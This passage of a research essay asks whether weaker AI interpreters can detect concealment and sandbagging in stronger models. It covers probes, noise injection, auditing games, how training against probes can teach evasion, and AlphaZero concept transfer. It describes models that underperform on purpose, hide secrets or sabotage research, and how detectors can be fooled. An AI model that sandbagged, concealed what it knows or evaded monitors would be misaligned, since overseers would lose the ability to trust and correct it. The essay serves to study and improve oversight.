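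The demonstrations came from a stronger model, so this isn't evidence that weak supervision would work. But the method needed only one correct example per task, and people could perhaps work through one long program very carefully, even if they could never label thousands. The example has to come from a task where the model is sandbagging, because training Oak on other tasks didn't help.

### Can internals give concealment away?

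A model's internals may reveal information that its answers hide. The probes on quirky models revealed such information, and activation oracles sometimes named the secret words that models from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) had learned to conceal.

The auditing game tested probes under more realistic conditions. The blue team told each model to play an honest or a dishonest character, recorded its activations on simple statements, and trained a probe to tell the two roles apart. A weak interpreter could do the same, because it only has to know which role it asked the model to play, not whether our statement about the program is true.

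On Cedar, these probes indicated deception across many tasks. Their scores were higher without the password than when it unlocked Cedar's full ability, even after the researchers controlled for whether its answers were right. The blue team noticed the high scores but didn't trust the probes enough to act on them. The probes didn't work on Oak, and unrelated habits that the red team had trained into some models caused false alarms.

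The blue team checked its probes by telling a model to underperform and seeing whether the probe's score rose as the model's performance fell. Oak's probe failed this check, so the team disregarded that probe. A weak interpreter could run the same test, but the test can't rule out that deliberate underperformance looks different inside the model when nobody has asked for it.

Another test needs even less interpretation: the interpreter doesn't have to understand any activations, though it does need questions it can grade. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice et al., 2025) adds random noise to a model, which normally makes it perform worse. If the model performs better, the noise may have disrupted whatever was holding it back. This recovered the full performance of Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters, in a setting where nobody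 had told it to underperform. The results were more ambiguous when Taylor and colleagues tried noise on the models from their game.

A frozen target also can't learn from one investigation how to evade the next, so the interpreter can return to the same weights with a better tool. But if the target recognizes a test, its activations may differ from those in ordinary use. The interpreter can reduce this risk by examining activations from real conversations, but then it can't choose its own test cases.

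A weaker interpreter is also at a disadvantage when the evidence conflicts. If a probe indicates deception but the stronger model gives a plausible explanation, the interpreter may not be able to judge it. In AuditBench, white-box tools stopped helping on average when the target models had been given the more effective training not to admit their behaviour.

### What happens if developers train on the interpreter's verdicts?

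Suppose developers penalize the large model whenever a probe indicates that it is hiding something. Training can stop the model from hiding things, or it can change the model's activations so that the probe no longer detects the concealment. The training signal is the same in both cases. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work showing that training can enable models to evade detectors that read their internals.

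They didn't let the red team train against such detectors, because they wanted to represent a situation where developers keep white-box tools out of training. Their fairly encouraging results with probes therefore apply only to that situation.

Using verdicts to choose between models creates a milder version of the problem. Imagine 100 models, 20 of which conceal something. The interpreter catches 16 of these and raises no false alarms. Discarding those 16 reduces the share of models that conceal something from 20% to about 5% (4 of 84), but running the same interpreter again would find none of the remaining four. If developers then build their next models from these 84, the interpreter's earlier success rate is no longer a good guide to how much it will catch.

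Once developers train the target on the interpreter's verdicts, the interpreter becomes a supervisor and the target its student. The target can then learn the interpreter's systematic errors, as a student learns from wrong labels. Developers could keep a second interpreter out of training, but this would help only if it made different mistakes from the first.

### Which setup is more exposed to concealment?

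If a model has merely learned to withhold something, supervision can work well even if nobody detects the concealment, but it needs a few correct demonstrations of the task where the model is withholding. With only flawed demonstrations, or correct ones for easier tasks, I expect supervision to recover part of the hidden ability at best. An interpreter doesn't need demonstrations of the task, but the auditing game shows how hard it is to know when to trust a probe's results.

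I think supervision is more vulnerable than interpretation to strategic withholding. Training on weak labels can favour a student that answers honestly only where its supervisor can check, and the case for the method assumes that the model has no motive to do this. A weaker interpreter at least has evidence other than the model's answers. It keeps this advantage only if the target stays frozen during the investigation and neither training nor selection has used the interpreter's verdicts. It must also be able to check its readings on cases where it knows whether the target is concealing something.

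The last condition is the hardest to meet. Researchers can test a probe on a model that was given a secret to keep or told to underperform, but they don't yet have a confirmed example of a model that strategically withholds what it knows without prompting or special training.

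## What happens as the gap in ability grows?

As the large model becomes more capable, the small model is less likely to understand everything the large model might hide, which makes concealment harder to deal with.

In weak-to-strong supervision, a stronger student brings better representations to the task. Larger students recovered more of the performance gap on language tasks, though not in chess. The supervisor doesn't need to understand the student's representations, but an interpreter has to explain what its target's representations stand for. A stronger target may use concepts that the interpreter can't recognize or put into words.

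Suppose the large model has a feature that responds to a particular combination of delayed actions and unchecked assumptions in programs. The feature predicts very well which programs will do damage, but programmers have no name for this combination. The small model could examine hundreds of examples without identifying what they have in common.

### Better explainers and bigger targets

In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, and also varied the size of each model. According to Atkinson and Feucht's summary, scores rose slowly as the explainer grew. Larger simulators were better at predicting activations from a description, though they still fell short of people. Scores dropped sharply as the model being explained grew.

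These models are now several generations old, so the scores are mostly of historical interest. The drop is still informative because GPT-4 was presumably far more capable than any of the models it explained. A model can apparently become harder to explain while it is still much less capable than its interpreter.

Unfamiliar concepts are only one possible reason for a low score. OpenAI suggests that the method may do worse on larger models because later layers are harder to explain. It also notes that a neuron might represent many concepts at once, or a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for. You can't tell from a low score which of these is the cause.

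Some of the difficulty came from choosing neurons as the thing to explain. In one layer, the researchers searched for directions that were easier to explain. They had GPT-4 describe a random direction, adjusted the direction so that its activations better matched the simulator's predictions, and repeated both steps. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for that layer's neurons. But this procedure selects directions for being easy to explain, so it doesn't show how much of the layer's computation they account for.

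*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found that even GPT-4's most confident explanations had little or no causal efficacy, meaning they identified little or nothing of what the neurons contribute to the model's behaviour. A stronger explainer may therefore be better at predicting activations without being much better at identifying what the neurons do.

### Stronger auditors, same targets

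Two tests from 2026 vary the auditor's strength, but both concern what models do or write rather than their activations. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), nine models audited the same 22 transcripts, and general capability correlated strongly with success at identifying how someone had sabotaged the work.

*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) pairs auditors and targets of several sizes. The auditor probes a target, and another model judges how safely the target behaves. Stronger auditors lowered the scores of safe targets. With the strongest auditor, these scores were so close together that the test no longer showed differences between the safe models. The researchers therefore chose an auditor whose capability suited the targets instead of the strongest one. So a stronger auditor can find more problems and still be worse for comparing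 models.

AuditBench did give its investigator access to internals, but Sheshadri and colleagues used the same investigator throughout and varied its tools. They released versions of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 14B with the same hidden behaviours, so researchers could make the missing comparison by testing investigators of different strengths on both. This would show how much worse a weak interpreter does when the target is larger, although the two targets also come from different model families. It wouldn't show what happens with unfamiliar concepts, because people chose all 14 behaviours and can easily describe them.

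### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Researchers have tried to understand a chess program that is far better than any human. The program, Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, learned the game by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from its network and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

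AlphaZero chooses its moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For any position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the preference and that a direction *v* in the network's activations represents it. If *z*ₜ⁺ is the list of activations after *t* moves of the preferred line, and *z*ₜ⁻ is the list for a worse line, they solve

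minimize ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v·z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v·z*ₜ⁻ for every *t*

Here ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries, and keeping it small favours directions with few nonzero entries. In practice one must also exclude *v* = 0, which satisfies every inequality. If the plan *avoids* something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Comparing the preferred line with worse ones that branch off at different moves narrows the possible directions.

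For example, suppose each list has only two entries. After the first and second moves, the lists are (5, 2) and (6, 1) on the preferred line, and (3, 4) and (2, 3) on the worse one. The direction (1, 0) satisfies both inequalities, because 5 is more than 3 and 6 is more than 2, while (0, 1) satisfies neither.

AlphaZero's own preferences supply the labels, so nobody has to label any positions and the weaker party's misunderstandings can't get into the labels. In this respect, the method is safer than a probe trained on a weak interpreter's own judgements.

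The method produces many directions, including some for familiar ideas and some that apply to only one position. To favour advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then applied two filters.

The researchers first filtered the concepts by teachability. For each concept, they collected other positions where the same direction satisfied the inequalities. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in less than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions, tested it on the rest, and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. Many of the discarded directions may have been familiar or useless, so this figure doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's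 knowledge is unteachable.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers recorded activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and those from human games spanned 7,857. A concept passed if, for every number of directions the researchers used, directions taken from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct *v* more accurately than the same number taken from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

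According to Schut and colleagues' 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

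| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least about 0.32 for these rises and falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than 7. This is still reasonable evidence that the scores rose, but it is much weaker than it would be if the published standard error were right.

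It is also unclear why the grandmasters' scores rose. The AI students had a comparison group that trained on random positions, but the grandmasters had none. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, the grandmasters may have started looking for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with players who already look for such moves routinely, but they can't rule it out. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier by chance. They present the study as a proof of concept, and with four participants it can't support much more than that.

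In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened the position of Black's king, which made a queen sacrifice possible a few moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying it and two of four afterwards.

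Another concept, which involved gaining space while behind in material, seems not to have been conveyed. Schut and colleagues describe a grandmaster who rejected AlphaZero's move because it seemed to let Black keep the extra material. The player knew about both space and material but weighted them differently than AlphaZero did. An interpreter could likewise recognize every concept a target uses and still misjudge what the target will do.

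Even where the grandmasters improved, nobody produced a clear statement of what they had learned. The researchers describe the first concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve longer-term goals, which would fit many chess plans. They point out that any description in words will resemble existing ideas, and that a truly new concept may need a new word. As a partial solution, they mapped how the directions for the new concepts relate to those for known concepts, such as control of space.

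A weaker AI interpreter could end up in the same position. Our small model might learn from examples to recognize the programs that activate the large model's nameless feature, yet be unable to explain what they have in common. Even to recognize them, it would have to be able to follow the programs. The grandmasters could understand AlphaZero's plans once they saw them, but a beginner probably couldn't have. All four players were rated between 2600 and 2800, so the study can't show how learning declines as the gap grows.

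### Do stronger models become easier or harder to read?

There may be no steady trend. In 2019, Evan Hubinger described a conjecture by Chris Olah, who led interpretability research at OpenAI at the time. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, the relationship between ability and interpretability goes down, up and down again:

- Very simple models, such as linear regressions, are easy to understand.
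- Somewhat more capable models are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on muddled approximations.
- Models approaching human ability have room for clearer concepts. Olah's example was that InceptionV1, an image classifier, is easier to interpret than the less capable AlexNet.
- Beyond human ability, the concepts stay clear but become increasingly alien to people.

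Olah thought the concepts of very strong models would be extremely useful to anyone who mastered them but would take more and more effort to understand. He didn't expect a sudden collapse at the end. The grandmasters' experience fits this fairly well, although it can't confirm the shape of the whole curve.

If the conjecture is right, the final decline should depend on the interpreter. For a weak AI interpreter, it might begin around the interpreter's own level, so our small model could struggle with concepts that people still find familiar. Hubinger thinks the decline may come from assuming a human overseer, and that a stronger, "amplified" overseer, such as a person working with AI assistance, might avoid it.

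The evidence for the improvement in the middle is weak. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* tested how well people could interpret nine image models and found no improvement with scale. In the neuron study, larger language models were harder to explain. These models may still have been in the confusing range, or single neurons may have been the wrong things to study, but neither result is what one would expect from the rising part of the curve.

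A more hopeful view is that capable models will share many of our concepts because those concepts are useful for understanding the world. Burns and colleagues cite a hypothesis by John Wentworth that neural networks tend to develop "natural abstractions", and these would be easier to elicit. A stronger model might then gain many new concepts but keep the old ones. The small model wouldn't have to understand everything about the large model, as long as it could find the concept of a program deleting a file.

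AlphaZero provides some of the best evidence that a system can surpass humans and still share many of their concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that probes could recover many human chess concepts from its network, even though it had never seen a human game and nothing in its training rewarded playing like a person. But a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. AlphaZero also shared the rules and goal of chess with human players, which may have led both towards the same ideas. In less constrained domains, human and AI concepts might overlap less.

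AlphaZero thus seems to have both familiar and unfamiliar concepts. A weaker interpreter's success depends on which kind produces the behaviour it needs to explain. If the large model decides which programs are dangerous mostly by using its nameless feature, a small model that finds only the familiar concept of deletion will have an incomplete explanation.

### Answers the model has already seen

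Today's language models may make both setups look easier than they will be later. One reason, which Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage, is that the text a strong model learns from contains many human answers to the kinds of question used in the experiments. The model has therefore already seen human-level performance, and weak labels only have to bring it out. Superhuman knowledge might not appear in any text, and a model that acquired it another way might represent it less prominently.

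In our example, the large model was probably trained on many discussions of programs that delete files by accident, including explanations of what was wrong. The small model's labels could be enough to connect our statement with that knowledge. They might be much less effective if the large model had discovered a kind of fault that nobody had written about.

The experiment with the DINO image networks reduced this problem, but the probes still had to find categories that people can recognize, such as dog breeds. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about knowledge beyond human ability.

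Leakage may make interpretation look better than it is in a second way, though this is an inference and not a claim by Burns and colleagues. A language model learns many of its concepts from human writing, and its interpreter has usually learned from similar writing, so the interpreter already has words for those concepts. This is why features for informal French or for words about reputation are easy to name. If future models learn more from their own experience, their knowledge could become harder to elicit and their concepts harder to name.

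AlphaZero helps separate these two effects because it learned without human games. Probes still found familiar concepts in it, so shared concepts don't depend entirely on leakage. But researchers struggled to describe its new concepts, and this is the part of interpretation whose difficulty studies of language models are most likely to understate.

Researchers could imitate the problem by leaving a subject, such as organic chemistry, out of the small model's training data. The small model would then interpret a larger model trained on that subject. People would know the right names for the larger model's concepts, so they could judge whether the small model's descriptions were useful. None of the studies described here has tried this.

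### Crossing the gap in smaller steps

One might cross a large gap in stages, as bootstrapping does in supervision. Burns and colleagues tested this in chess, with two models of intermediate size between the first supervisor and the final student. PGR improved, especially for the largest students. As the gap grew, accuracy levelled off with ordinary training but kept rising with bootstrapping.

In preliminary experiments on the other tasks, bootstrapping helped little or not at all, probably because smaller steps help when PGR falls as the gap grows, which happened only in chess. Consider an invented case where the first supervisor scores 40% and three increasingly strong models have ceilings of 50%, 60% and 70%:

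| How PGR changes with the gap | PGR for each small step | PGR for one large step | Final accuracy with three small steps | Final accuracy with one large step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls, as in chess | 40% | 5% | 58.2% | 41.5% |
| Rises, as on language tasks | 20% | 50% | 50.5% | 55.0% |

In the first row, the small steps raise accuracy from 40% to 44%, then 50.4%, then 58.2%. In the second row, each step recovers so little that going directly to the largest model works better.

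Likewise, a chain of interpreters would presumably help if interpretation gets much worse as the gap grows. That decline seems plausible, but nobody has measured it with interpreters weaker than their targets. Neighbouring models in the chain could also be more similar to each other, which should make their activations easier to read.

The chain of interpreters would still have to pass its findings back down to the small model, which bootstrapping doesn't require. In supervision, only labels pass from one model to the next, and the last student does the task itself. Suppose a medium-sized model learns what the large model's nameless feature means. It then has to explain this to our small model, which may not have the concepts to understand the explanation, so the chain has moved the problem down a step without solving it.

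Examples might work better than words, as they did for the grandmasters. The medium model could illustrate the concept with short programs that the small model can follow. The small model could then predict which new programs will activate the feature and check its predictions against the large model's activations. If the predictions are right, the small model has learned something useful, even if it can't name the concept. But the short examples might leave out whatever makes the concept important in long programs.

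Mistakes could also accumulate. If each of three explanations in a chain has a 90% chance of being right, and an error at any stage makes the final one wrong, the final one is right about 73% of the time. Unlike a student in bootstrapping, a later model in this chain can correct such an error only by testing the explanation it was given.

Finally, the small model has to rely on the medium one, which is more capable and might also conceal something. The small model would have to inspect the medium model in the same way before using its reports, so the chain is only as reliable as its least reliable inspection. Researchers could start by planting the same secrets in models of several sizes, so that they know which reports are correct at every step.
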